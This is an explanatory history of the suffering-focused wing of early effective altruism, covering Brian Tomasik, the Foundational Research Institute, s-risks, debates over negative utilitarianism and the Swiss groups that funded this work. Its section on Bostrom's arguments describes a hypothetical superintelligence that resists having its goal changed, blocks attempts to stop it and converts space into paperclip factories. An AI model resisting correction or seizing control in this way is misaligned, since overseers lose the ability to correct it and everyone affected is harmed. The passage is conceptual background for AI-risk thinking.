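# The suffering-focused strand of early effective altruism and its concern with AI

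## Effective altruism around 2013 and the basic terms

Effective altruism is a social movement and research field whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It took shape between about 2008 and 2013. Most effective altruists who worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) feared that it would end humanity, but around 2013 a small group, most of them Swiss or German and much influenced by the American essayist Brian Tomasik, came to fear more that it would fill the universe with suffering. They worked through Swiss and German effective altruist organisations and through the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which opened in 2013 and renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020.

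Their moral outlook is called suffering-focused ethics, a term that covers any moral view that gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. One such view is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that minimises total suffering, and gives happiness no weight or much less weight than suffering. The better-known classical utilitarianism counts the two equally and holds that the right act is the one that maximises happiness minus suffering. Much of the disagreement about AI starts from this difference.

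### The groups that fed the movement

The charity evaluator GiveWell explained in a blog post, *Effective altruism* (2013), what its staff took the new name to mean: doing the most good with each dollar and hour, choosing causes on that basis instead of by prior attachment, and treating every belief as open to revision. In the same post, GiveWell disagreed with groups in the movement that wanted to work on basic philosophical questions, such as whether enabling a birth is worth as much as averting a death. GiveWell thought such questions important but doubted that more research would make much progress on them. The suffering-focused group was firmly in favor of working on them, and the answer to the question about births greatly affects how much one should want a large future.

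Jacy Reese Anthis, who took part in effective altruism from the early days, gives his own account of it in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022). He counts at least four communities that grew together between 2008 and 2012, and stresses that they overlapped.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell in 2007, after they and some colleagues in finance had looked for good evidence on charities and found little.

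A second community formed at Oxford. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 to encourage people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site, 64 people joined in the first year and pledged $21 million between them. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The two projects needed an umbrella charity, and in December 2011 their members voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had not intended the name for public use, but it spread and replaced alternatives such as "rational altruism". Jeff Kaufman, who had asked for suggestions in *A Name for a Movement?* (2012), noted in February 2013 that the community seemed to have settled on "effective altruism".

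Oxford also had the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's prospects. It started with three salaried researchers besides the director. AI was not yet the main focus of its academic work. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

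The third community is the rationalists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI works to ensure that very powerful AI is safe. LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better, grew up around the institute. The forum came out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the Oxford-based FHI helped start in 2006.

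Felicifia is the least known of the four and matters most for the suffering-focused strand. It was a web forum for utilitarians. Seth Baum began it as a blog in 2006, and Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper relaunched it in 2008. Ord, MacAskill and Tomasik all wrote there. According to the EA Forum's article *Felicifia*, its users were already discussing the welfare of wild animals and taking a well-paid job to give the money away. They also discussed AI charities. A LessWrong post about Felicifia pointed readers to a thread on whether the Singularity Institute was the best charity.

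Muehlhauser published *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013) in July 2013, just after the first Effective Altruism Summit had brought most of these people together in the San Francisco Bay Area. He listed the areas roughly in order of size and visibility: poverty reduction, "meta" work such as promoting effective altruism itself, the far future, and animal suffering. He placed FHI and MIRI under the far future, whose supporters, he wrote, thought that nearly all potential value lay in the well-being of the astronomical numbers of people who might one day live. Under animal suffering, he named Tomasik as an inspiration alongside Peter Singer and David Pearce. None of the four areas clearly fit someone concerned with suffering in the far future.

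Concern for the far future was common by then but did not dominate. The movement's first survey, in 2014, reached 813 people who considered themselves members. They could select as many causes as they liked, and 71 per cent selected global poverty, while 54 per cent selected at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk".

### The usual argument for caring about AI

The far-future group took its central argument from a short paper, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the stars and how many possible lives are lost while settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10^13 stars. With technologies for which engineers had already made a serious case, each star could power some 10^42 computing operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so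 the supercluster could run about 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each second of delay loses roughly 10^29 possible lives. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, Bostrom also gives a more cautious count, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still puts the loss at more than ten trillion lives a second.

This looks like an argument for hurrying. Bostrom drew a different lesson from it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a minute fraction of the total, whereas a disaster that stops the expansion for good wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years. Cutting the risk of such a disaster by a single percentage point is therefore worth, on Bostrom's reckoning, a delay of over ten million years, and the utilitarian's instruction to maximise expected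 utility boils down to "Minimize existential risk!" (Effective altruists have since used the phrase "astronomical waste" mostly for the expansion that fails, as the EA Forum's article *Astronomical waste* points out, although Bostrom coined it for the expansion that comes late.)

One of the two main assumptions in Bostrom's argument is that future lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, because people commonly suppose that even present lives are worth living, and because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster would probably also be able to provide at least minimally decent conditions. Much of the suffering-focused case is based on the possibility that such a civilisation might not provide them.

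Bostrom also assumed that the value of adding happy people to the world is proportional to their number. He pointed out that on a "person-affecting" view, which holds that we have obligations mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, extinction is bad because it would cut short the lives of some six billion living people by about forty years each. That makes extinction comparable to world poverty or disease, unless some of those people could live long enough to benefit from space colonization themselves. A negative utilitarian moves further from Bostrom's assumption, giving little or no weight to the 10^38 happy minds and full weight to any miserable ones. The arithmetic that allows for so many happy minds also allows for astronomical numbers of miserable ones.

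The term "existential risk", or x-risk, covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the possibilities into "bangs", which are sudden extinctions; "crunches", where humanity survives but never develops much further; "shrieks", where an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow band of what would have been desirable; and "whimpers", where such a civilisation slowly loses everything people value. He thought it misguided to put the total probability below 25 per cent, but described this as his subjective opinion.

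AI appeared in two of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. Among the "bangs", or sudden extinctions, he ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth by likelihood, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation humanity might be living in. He later ranked it higher.

Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a mind far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, including scientific research, social skills and general wisdom. Neither a chess computer nor a large corporation qualifies. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that such a mind could be dangerous without malice. It could invent technologies that nobody else has and block attempts to stop it, so it would probably achieve its goals. Those goals would not have to be humane, and could be anything, including making as many paperclips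 as possible. A superintelligence with that goal would resist having it changed, because it would make fewer paperclips if it wanted something else. A mistake by the programmers at the start would therefore become permanent, and the machine would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

This is the paperclip maximizer, the stock example of what the suffering-focused writers called uncontrolled AI, meaning powerful AI that does not pursue the goals its makers intended. Controlled AI is powerful AI that does pursue those goals. Bostrom expected controlled AI to be capable of ending disease, poverty and every kind of unnecessary suffering, and of protecting humanity against other existential risks, such as nanotechnology. He therefore favoured building it as soon as possible, though with great care.

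### A future that never comes and a future full of misery

Most people who accepted this reasoning saw the disaster as a loss, because a paperclip universe would have no people, friendship, art or anything else worth having. The suffering-focused group asked instead what such a universe would contain. A machine that rebuilds galaxies needs workers, factories and computer simulations, and some of these might be able to suffer. Human settlers could also bring suffering. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) judged that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering, and recommended working to ensure "that an intergalactic future will be good if it happens" rather than working to ensure that it happens.

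Bostrom had noticed that his definition depended on a value judgment. He wrote in 2002 that if Schopenhauer was right and it really is better not to exist, then a humanity that chose to die out would not have suffered an existential disaster; the definition of a "bang" tacitly assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing. He also allowed that a world ruled by one selfish mind could be "worse than worthless", but he classed it as a "shriek", along with futures that are pleasant enough but fall short of what they might have been. This classification matters little to a classical utilitarian who expects the good futures to be enormous, since anything far from the best loses nearly all the possible value, but for somebody who cares chiefly about suffering, it puts the worst outcomes in the same category as some of the tolerable ones.

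David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made this complaint in an essay for FRI, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), and proposed a separate term, suffering risk or s-risk, for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has existed on Earth. Since 2019, the essay has used a slightly different definition, under which the suffering must be significant relative to the future suffering that one expects and could do something about. This threshold depends on one's forecast, so people who agree on the definition can still disagree about which events meet it.

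Althaus and Gloor give an example of an s-risk that is not an x-risk. Suppose that the future already holds 10^35 happy individuals, and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. Roughly 10^11 humans have ever lived, so the unhappy individuals would outnumber them by about a hundred trillion to one. This is an s-risk on any reading. It is not an x-risk, because civilisation has survived and flourished, with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, and has lost almost none of its potential. Althaus and Gloor concede only a loss in the weak sense that the future would have been better still if the 10^25 had been happy too. A classical utilitarian who counts a happy life and an unhappy one as equal and opposite would subtract one part in ten billion from the future's value and still judge it extremely good. To judge it bad on balance, a person would have to give one unhappy life more weight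 than ten billion happy ones. Some suffering-focused views do, but a person can think the event was worth preventing without holding such a view.

An existential catastrophe can also happen without astronomical suffering, as it would if a comet killed everyone and nothing sentient followed. Many cases involve both, such as an uncontrolled AI that wipes out humanity and then creates vast numbers of suffering minds for its own purposes. This overlap probably explains why even people inside the group kept using the terms loosely. In the title of his talk at a 2017 effective altruism conference, Max Daniel called s-risks "the worst existential risks".

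The distinction matters because the same precautions may not reduce both risks. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value together, partly because measures against one may make another more likely. Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets whose possible outcomes are all the futures that might follow, a few of them utopian and some horrible. How attractive the tickets are depends on how much one minds the horrible outcomes.

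### Chronology, 2006 to 2020

The entries on Tomasik, FRI and s-risks up to 2017 follow Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*.

- **June 2006:** Tomasik puts his essays on utilitarianism online. In 2008 he renames the collection "Essays on Reducing Suffering".
- **2008:** Carey and Cooper open the second version of Felicifia.
- **December 2011:** The Oxford groups vote for the name "Centre for Effective Altruism".
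- **July 2013:** Tomasik runs a poll on Facebook to name a new organisation for research on future suffering, and FRI comes into being.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **September 2016:** Althaus and Gloor publish their essay on astronomical suffering.
- **June 2017:** Daniel gives his talk on s-risks at Effective Altruism Global in Boston.
- **March 2020:** FRI becomes the Center on Long-Term Risk.

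## Why this group put suffering first

### Tomasik's change of mind

Until 2006 Brian Tomasik was, by his own description, "a very ordinary utilitarian" in the manner of Peter Singer. According to the history on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, he thought creating new happiness was a moral priority, even if it meant bringing new beings into existence. That June, aged 19, he sent some questions to David Pearce, a British philosopher whose *The Hedonistic Imperative* calls for using technology to abolish suffering. Pearce urged him to get a website and soon reserved utilitarian-essays.com for him.

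Tomasik's views shifted over the rest of the year as he thought about how awful suffering can be. Pearce's writing on the subject resonated with him, and another friend believed that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. Tomasik came to feel that happiness "just couldn't compare" with the awfulness of something like torture. By 2008 he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism, and he changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". The new title was partly tactical, since "utilitarianism" puts many people off, whereas almost everyone favours reducing suffering.

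Tomasik did not share all of Pearce's views. Pearce hopes for minds that run on "gradients of bliss", motivated by differences between pleasant states instead of by pleasure and pain. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik says he is very unsure whether such minds are possible, and he doubts that "our robot descendants" would be altruistic enough to build them.

Tomasik's other early cause was wild animals. The EA Forum entry on him suggests that he did perhaps more than anyone else to establish wild animal welfare as a field. Many wild animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so anyone who counts every animal's suffering has to consider a vast number of short and probably painful lives. Insects are far more numerous than other animals and have far simpler minds. A person who worries about them already accepts that a small nervous system very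 unlike ours might suffer, and that a modest chance of suffering deserves attention when the numbers are enormous. The same reasoning applies to computer programs, if a program could be a mind at all.

Tomasik took some years to accept that it could. In autumn 2005 a friend pointed him to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and he assumed Kurzweil was crazy. He discovered Bostrom and Yudkowsky in 2006 and took the Singularity Institute more seriously, but he recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that he was too embarrassed by its name to mention it to people. In autumn 2007 he switched his college major to computer science to understand AI better. At first this made him more sceptical, because machine learning looked like statistics with a grander name and AI programs looked like "just a bunch of hacks".

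Cognitive science changed his mind. From about 2008, he came to see the brain as a deterministic information processor made of distinct algorithms, which could look as dumb up close as the ones he had dismissed. Existing AI now seemed to him to differ from a brain only in degree. This made human-level AI more believable and removed a reason for thinking that only animals can suffer.

Tomasik graduated from Swarthmore College in 2009 and worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine until 2013, the year he helped start FRI. In 2014 he estimated a roughly 75 per cent chance of human-level AI within about 300 years, barring major disasters. He had not yet found a detailed analysis of how people who care most about preventing suffering should approach AI.

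### Strict, lexical and weak versions

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) credits Tomasik with coining the term "suffering-focused ethics", which was meant to unite people who disagree about theory. Even negative utilitarians disagree considerably among themselves. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, sorted their views by strength in a February 2013 essay, and his labels are still used.

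A large future might contain 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and a small one 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The large future would then be ten copies of the small one.

| View | What happiness counts for | Preferred future |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | As much as suffering | Large (990 against 99) |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, suffering weighted 10 times | Less than suffering | Large (900 against 90) |
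| Weak negative utilitarianism, suffering weighted 200 times | Much less than suffering | Small (−100 against −1,000) |
| Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism | Nothing can outweigh suffering past a certain point | Small, if only the large future passes that point |
| Lexical negative utilitarianism | It only breaks ties | Small (1 unit of suffering against 10) |
| Strict negative utilitarianism (Ord's "absolute" version) | Nothing | Small (1 unit of suffering against 10) |

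Strict and lexical negative utilitarians disagree only when two futures contain equal suffering. In that case, a lexical negative utilitarian would choose the future with more happiness, while a strict one would be indifferent.

On the weak view, the verdict depends on how heavily someone weights suffering relative to happiness. Both futures have 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, so someone who weights suffering less than 100 times as heavily as happiness should welcome more of both in that ratio. Someone who weights it more than 100 times as heavily should think an empty universe better than either future. The name "weak" is therefore slightly misleading, since a large enough weight gives much the same verdicts as the strict view.

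### Reasons for the priority

Tomasik left classical utilitarianism because of a judgement about torture, which gives people who do not share it little reason to follow him. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), published by FRI, Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino present four partly overlapping intuitions, any of which, they argue, can support making suffering a moral priority. They do not build a complete theory, and they point out that most suffering-focused views allow other things to matter as well.

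Some of the intuitions in this tradition concern the creation of new lives. Vinding cites the philosopher Jan Narveson, who favoured making existing people happy but was neutral about creating new happy people. On Narveson's view, there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life but no comparable reason to create a happy one. Others think happiness is good only because it is the absence of suffering.

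Relying on several intuitions raises the chance that at least one is right. If a reader gives each of four independent intuitions a 30 per cent chance of being right, that chance is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76 per cent. Gloor and Mannino's intuitions overlap, so their gain is smaller. Such intuitions also support different conclusions. Narveson's gives no reason to prefer curing a living person's headache to buying her a good dinner, and a judgement about torture does not cover headaches. The intuitions have much more similar implications for whether to fill galaxies with new people, because each either reduces the value of the additional happy lives or makes the miserable ones harder to justify.

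*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) develops the idea that happiness is the absence of something bad. Gloor's scale of experiences has no positive side, unlike the usual one, which runs from bad through neutral to good. An experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving to change it. A craving here is a conscious, visceral need for the present experience to be different, such as a smoker's longing for a cigarette or the wish for a headache to stop. The stronger the craving, the worse the experience. Ecstasy, absorption in work and meditative calm are equally good if they contain no cravings. Gloor thinks dreamless sleep and non-existence are plausibly just as good, since they contain no cravings either. It follows that a universe with nobody in it has nothing wrong with it, at least as far as experiences go.

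Gloor's main example is a person lying half-asleep in bed at three in the morning, completely comfortable. She learns that if she walked through the cold for a minute, she could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of her life, but she would remember none of it. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine for her to stay in bed. Many people will agree, but other features of the example could explain why. The loss of memory removes much of what people value in a great experience, and drowsy people often turn down things they would have been glad to do.

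Gloor's medical evidence is more direct. People with pain asymbolia report feeling pain without being bothered by it. If nobody has a reason to relieve such pain, then ordinary pain is probably bad because of the craving for it to end. This supports Gloor's account of suffering, but it does not show that pleasure has no value of its own, which is the claim classical utilitarians reject.

Gloor offered tranquilism only as an account of the value of experiences, to be combined with whatever else one thinks matters. He accepts that a person may decide on reflection to make pleasure one of her goals. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a later organisation in the same tradition, goes further in its book *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024), which argues that many things people seem to value for their own sake can be explained by how they help reduce problems such as involuntary suffering.

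### Ord's case against negative utilitarianism

Ord wrote his essay because he was surprised to find friends and acquaintances in effective altruism calling themselves negative utilitarians. As far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported the view. Knutsson (2016) answered with a list of philosophers, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who placed themselves in "the negative utilitarian family", and Thomas Metzinger, who proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism". But several people on the list hold weak or modified versions, and Knutsson suggests that Ord's remark may be fairer if it describes only the strict view.

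In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, whose inhabitants are about to lose nearly everything good in their lives, leaving muzak and potatoes as their only pleasures. A strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this. A lexical negative utilitarian has a reason, but would have to impose the same loss on everyone if it spared one inhabitant the prick of a rose thorn. A tranquilist can reply that people who do not miss their lost joys are no worse off. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade few people who are not already tranquilists.

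Ord objects that the weak version may be meaningless. "Suffering counts double" requires a common unit for happiness and suffering, and there is no natural one. If the unit is moral importance, then a unit of each matters equally by definition and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that this is just as much a problem for classical utilitarians, who need a common unit before they can say that happiness and suffering count the same. He seems to be right. In a video on the EA Forum, Benthamite suggests a physical unit, which involves comparing the happiest brain that a fixed number of elementary particles could form with the one that would suffer most. This gives the weak view a clear meaning, though it is hard to see why the answer to a moral question should depend on particles.

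The alternative is to measure happiness and suffering by how much they add to or subtract from a person's wellbeing. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness, so that each person gains 5 units of wellbeing. A negative utilitarian who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness calculates 10 − 50 = −40 and must try to stop them. Ord calls this the worse-for-everyone argument and regards it as his main one. He thinks people make such trades all the time, for example when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to get to the theatre.

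Knutsson denies that these are trades of suffering for happiness. A healthy person at the gym is probably not suffering, and if she is, the exercise spares her worse suffering later. This answers the gym and bus examples, but not the case in which Ord stipulates the numbers. The blog Thing of Things later defended Ord, arguing that negative utilitarianism misidentifies what is valuable. A negative utilitarian could deny that happiness adds to wellbeing in the way Ord assumes. Ord dismissed that as "a crazy view about what is good for someone", but four years later "Tranquilism" defended a very similar view in detail.

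Another, less drastic response is to let people trade suffering for happiness within their own lives, and to give suffering extra weight only when one person suffers for another's happiness. Karl Popper, whose remarks in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* inspired negative utilitarianism, objected especially to outweighing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure". In an astronomically large future, most of the beings who suffer would not be the ones who enjoy themselves, so Ord's main argument carries less weight there than it does when someone accepts discomfort for their own benefit, as in exercise.

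Ord suspects that many people drawn to negative utilitarianism really want to help whoever is worst off. He proposes testing this by asking whether they would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or bring some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses to help the wretched person is at least partly a prioritarian, someone who gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. But a prioritarian would also be especially concerned about the most miserable minds in a large future.

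### Whether any happiness can outweigh torture

Ord attributes the threshold version to Pearce, and it is the closest of the four to Tomasik's judgement about torture. It avoids the rose thorn problem because it allows happiness to outweigh a pinprick. Ord objects by imagining a long series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the one before. If each pain is only finitely worse than the next, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the threshold must say either that at some point a barely detectable difference in pain, or one extra pinprick, makes things infinitely worse, or that additional happiness eventually stops adding much value.

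Knutsson points out that some people are bald and others are not, yet no single hair makes the difference, and the line between ordinary and unoutweighable suffering could be vague in the same way. He also describes a version of the view in which the badness of suffering never jumps. If the value of happiness can never exceed a million units, however much of it there is, then happiness could outweigh suffering of 500,000 units but never suffering of two million. A drawback is that beyond a certain point extra happy people add almost no value, which contradicts Bostrom's assumption that value grows in proportion to their number, though a suffering-focused reader may not consider this a drawback.

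In *Pessimism about the Future*, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp places the threshold at about one hour of torture by electric shock. He thinks it is as reasonable to say that no amount of pleasure could counterbalance such an hour as to say that some amount could. He imagines an asteroid on course to end all sentient life on Earth, and concludes that it is at least as reasonable to think the impact would be good overall as to be optimistic or agnostic, though he does not argue that this pessimism is true. In support, he points out that most people who weigh torture against happiness have never been tortured, and those who have may not be able to recall how bad it was. This is a good reason to distrust confident pessimists as well as confident optimists.

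Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reached a similar threshold from premises that do not mention it. Call a life "lousy" if it is just barely not worth living. His two main premises are:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- However many happy lives one adds to the world, adding enough lousy lives alongside them makes the world worse.

Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number of lousy lives, say a thousand. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two thousand lousy ones, and so on for any number of tortured lives. That contradicts the first premise, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives. By the second premise, adding any number of happy people to the world makes it worse if enough lousy lives are added with them. One tortured life is worse than all of those lousy lives together, so adding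 the happy people along with one tortured person also makes the world worse, however many happy people there are.

The proof also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, and readers who find it incredible can reject a premise, for instance by holding that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lousy ones. He also notes that the threshold applies to whole lives and could be so low that perhaps no one will ever live a life that bad. Crisp's threshold differs because people have certainly already suffered an hour of torture.

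In 2013, Ord wrote that negative utilitarianism was a "non-starter" in mainstream philosophy. Within about a decade, two philosophers at his university were treating the threshold version, or something close to it, as a serious option, though neither defends strict negative utilitarianism.

### The world-destruction objection

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is older than effective altruism. In 1958 R. N. Smart named the view and pointed out that its followers should destroy the world if they could do it painlessly, since that would prevent all future suffering. Popper answered that he had only meant the reduction of suffering as one rule of thumb for public policy. Ord repeated Smart's objection in his essay.

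In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that classical utilitarians have the same problem. Suppose someone could kill everyone painlessly and replace them with beings who would have slightly more wellbeing in total. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the world were already a paradise without suffering. Knutsson credits the paradise case to Pearce, who proposed it in 2013, the year of Ord's essay.

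A classical utilitarian might answer that he should kill everyone only if better replacements are available, whereas a strict negative utilitarian should do so whenever he has the means. Knutsson thinks this answer is weaker than it sounds. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and killing everyone with engineered diseases would be extremely hard. AI is a more plausible cause of extinction, but it might create far more suffering minds than it removed. He also argues that killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is generally easier to defend than killing to make room for happier people. Both kinds of utilitarian have practical reasons to cooperate with others, and the suffering-focused group rejected violence largely for those reasons.

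Knutsson's argument has had some success. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who criticised negative utilitarianism in a 2022 draft, accepted that many common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism and so do little to decide between the two. He proposed new counterexamples, but Vinding argues in *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* that those have counterparts too. None of this helps against someone who rejects both theories because both can require killing everyone, and Knutsson does not claim that it does.

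### Whether pleasure and pain cost the same to produce

Besides values, the dispute involves a question of fact, which the researcher Carl Shulman raised in the 2012 blog post "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?" Hardly anyone would accept a minute of torture in return for a minute of the best experience they have ever had. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik cites this as one sign that extreme suffering is stronger than extreme happiness, and refers to Shulman's evolutionary explanation. Within seconds, a predator can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, and no single meal or mating can gain it as much, so it makes sense for the worst pains to be more intense than the best pleasures.

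An engineer who designs minds from scratch does not have to copy evolution. Shulman compared hardware built to produce as much pleasure as possible per joule with hardware built to produce as much pain as possible per joule, and saw no reason to expect the two amounts to differ. If he is right, the imbalance between pleasure and pain that people notice in their own lives is weak evidence of what a technologically advanced civilisation could create.

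Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody knows what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He asks whether a joule could produce more units of fear or of pride, and thinks the question about pleasure and pain may be equally meaningless. He adds that Shulman's comparison concerns total amounts, not intensity, and that it ignores the resources needed to design the hardware, which might be fewer for pain. The objection about units is strong, but it also counts against the claim that suffering will take fewer resources to produce than happiness.

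In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain to Animal Welfare* (2014), Adam Shriver uses neuroscience to argue that pleasure and pain are different types of experience, not opposite ends of one scale. His evidence comes from evolved brains, so it does not settle what engineers could build. In *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, the Center for Reducing Suffering argues more philosophically that if perfect contentment is the best possible state, there is no greater pleasure to match the worst pain.

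Shulman's argument is a challenge to people who believe torture outweighs happiness only because human pleasures are comparatively weak, but not to those who think no pleasure, however intense, could compensate for someone else's torture. Even if pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce, the balance between them in the future will depend on what its most powerful inhabitants decide to build.

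### What each view implies about the future

Some conclusions that people associate with this group require an extreme view. Strict and lexical negative utilitarians must prefer an empty universe to a magnificent one that contains a single pinprick. On Crisp's version of the threshold view, an empty universe is better than any that contains an hour of torture. A weak negative utilitarian has to know the proportions of happiness and suffering before she can make such a judgment. In Althaus and Gloor's example, the future contains ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, and she would wish that it never happened only if she weighted suffering more than ten billion times as heavily as happiness.

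She needs far less than that to make suffering her priority. Suffering can come first even if the large future, with its 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, has a 99 per cent chance of coming about. A classical utilitarian values a project that would make this future certain at 9.9 units, and one that would leave the odds alone but remove a tenth of the suffering at 0.99, so he works on survival. Somebody who weights suffering ten times as heavily values the two projects at 9 and 9.9, so she works on suffering, although she still thinks this future very good.

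The numbers are invented, and a slightly less effective second project would reverse the result. For a classical utilitarian, the second project would have to remove all the suffering just to match the first. Much therefore depends on how much suffering the future is likely to contain and whether anyone alive today can do much about it.

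## The Swiss and German groups and their research institute

Most of the people who took up these questions spoke German, and they first came together for reasons other than AI. They organised inside a secular humanist association in Basel, and for several years they spent far more on other charities and on animal campaigns than on research about the future.

The association, GBS Schweiz, was the Swiss chapter of the Giordano Bruno Foundation, a German think tank. Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Think Tank for Humanism and Enlightenment* describes the foundation's aim as developing a rational, evidence-based alternative to religion. From about 2011, Adriano Mannino, Jonas Vollmer, Lukas Gloor and others used the Swiss chapter to build an effective altruist movement. Mannino was a philosopher whose colleagues later called him "the main creative mind" behind many of their activities. Vollmer later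 wrote the organisation's annual plans, and Gloor wrote or co-wrote many of its essays, including "Tranquilism".

These first years are poorly documented. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which took over from GBS Schweiz, records the month its predecessor stopped work but not when it started.

Holly Morgan, who had helped start two English-speaking effective altruist groups, visited the Swiss at a camp in a ski resort, evidently in 2013, and described the camp in The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Camp in Switzerland*. About 30 people came, mostly Swiss. The Swiss had already set up a branch of Giving What We Can, a freethinkers' group at the University of Basel, three chapters of a student network called THINK, and FRI. That summer they had added Effective Altruism Switzerland to connect them. Morgan thought their biggest success had been a brief ban on meat in their university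 cafeteria, which led to 150 newspaper articles and a talk show appearance. She had noticed that effective altruists in Switzerland and Sweden cared more about animal activism than those in the English-speaking world. Of the camp talks she mentions, one was about wild animal suffering and none was about AI.

### Canteen menus and poker players

The German parent foundation joined in, and its page *Effektiver Altruismus* lists the charities the joint project supported. They included GiveWell, two deworming programmes, the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly (which sends cash to very poor people) and Animal Charity Evaluators (which evaluates animal charities roughly as GiveWell evaluates poverty charities). The list includes no AI organisation and would have seemed ordinary to an English-speaking effective altruist of the time.

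The group's own animal project, Sentience Politics, launched political initiatives for more vegetarian and vegan meals in public canteens. The group reasoned that farms slaughter some 60 billion animals a year and that a political campaign can change many people's meals for little money. The project accounted for about a quarter of the group's spending in 2013. It later became independent and collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote on banning factory farming. EAF, which had done much of the groundwork, gave the ban a chance of perhaps 1 to 10 per cent, and Swiss voters rejected it in September 2022.

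GBS Schweiz and a group of professional poker players started Raising for Effective Giving (REG) in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. The players promised part of their winnings to effective charities. The idea was that poker professionals, who make their living by maximising expected value, should easily see why a donor would do the same. About 50 players, many of them German, had joined by the time the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung described the project.

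REG turned out to be very good at raising money. It cost the Swiss groups about 48,000 francs in 2014. By EAF's own estimate, it brought in $5.16 million in 2018 that the players would not otherwise have given, or $4.94 million after expenses and opportunity costs. About 34 per cent of this went to charities concerned with the long-term future. That is roughly $1.75 million, considerably more than EAF planned to spend on all its own work in 2020. (MIRI was among the charities that received poker money.)

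### A research institute without a budget

FRI was much smaller. After Tomasik's Facebook poll in July 2013, a web address for the institute was registered at the end of August, and Tomasik left Microsoft in October to do research, according to Timelines. Volunteers did all the work that year, and the institute spent nothing. In 2014 it spent $28,422, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*.

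Morgan credited the Swiss with establishing FRI, while Tomasik writes that he "helped to create, organize, and advise" it. These can both be true, since the Swiss had offices, volunteers and a legal entity to receive donations, while Tomasik had the ideas and a readership. He says he raised FRI's entire 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee, whom he does not name. According to the Swiss accounts, GBS Schweiz and Effective Altruism Switzerland spent 72,261 francs on FRI that year. Presumably this was largely the money Tomasik had raised, but it can't be confirmed from the accounts.

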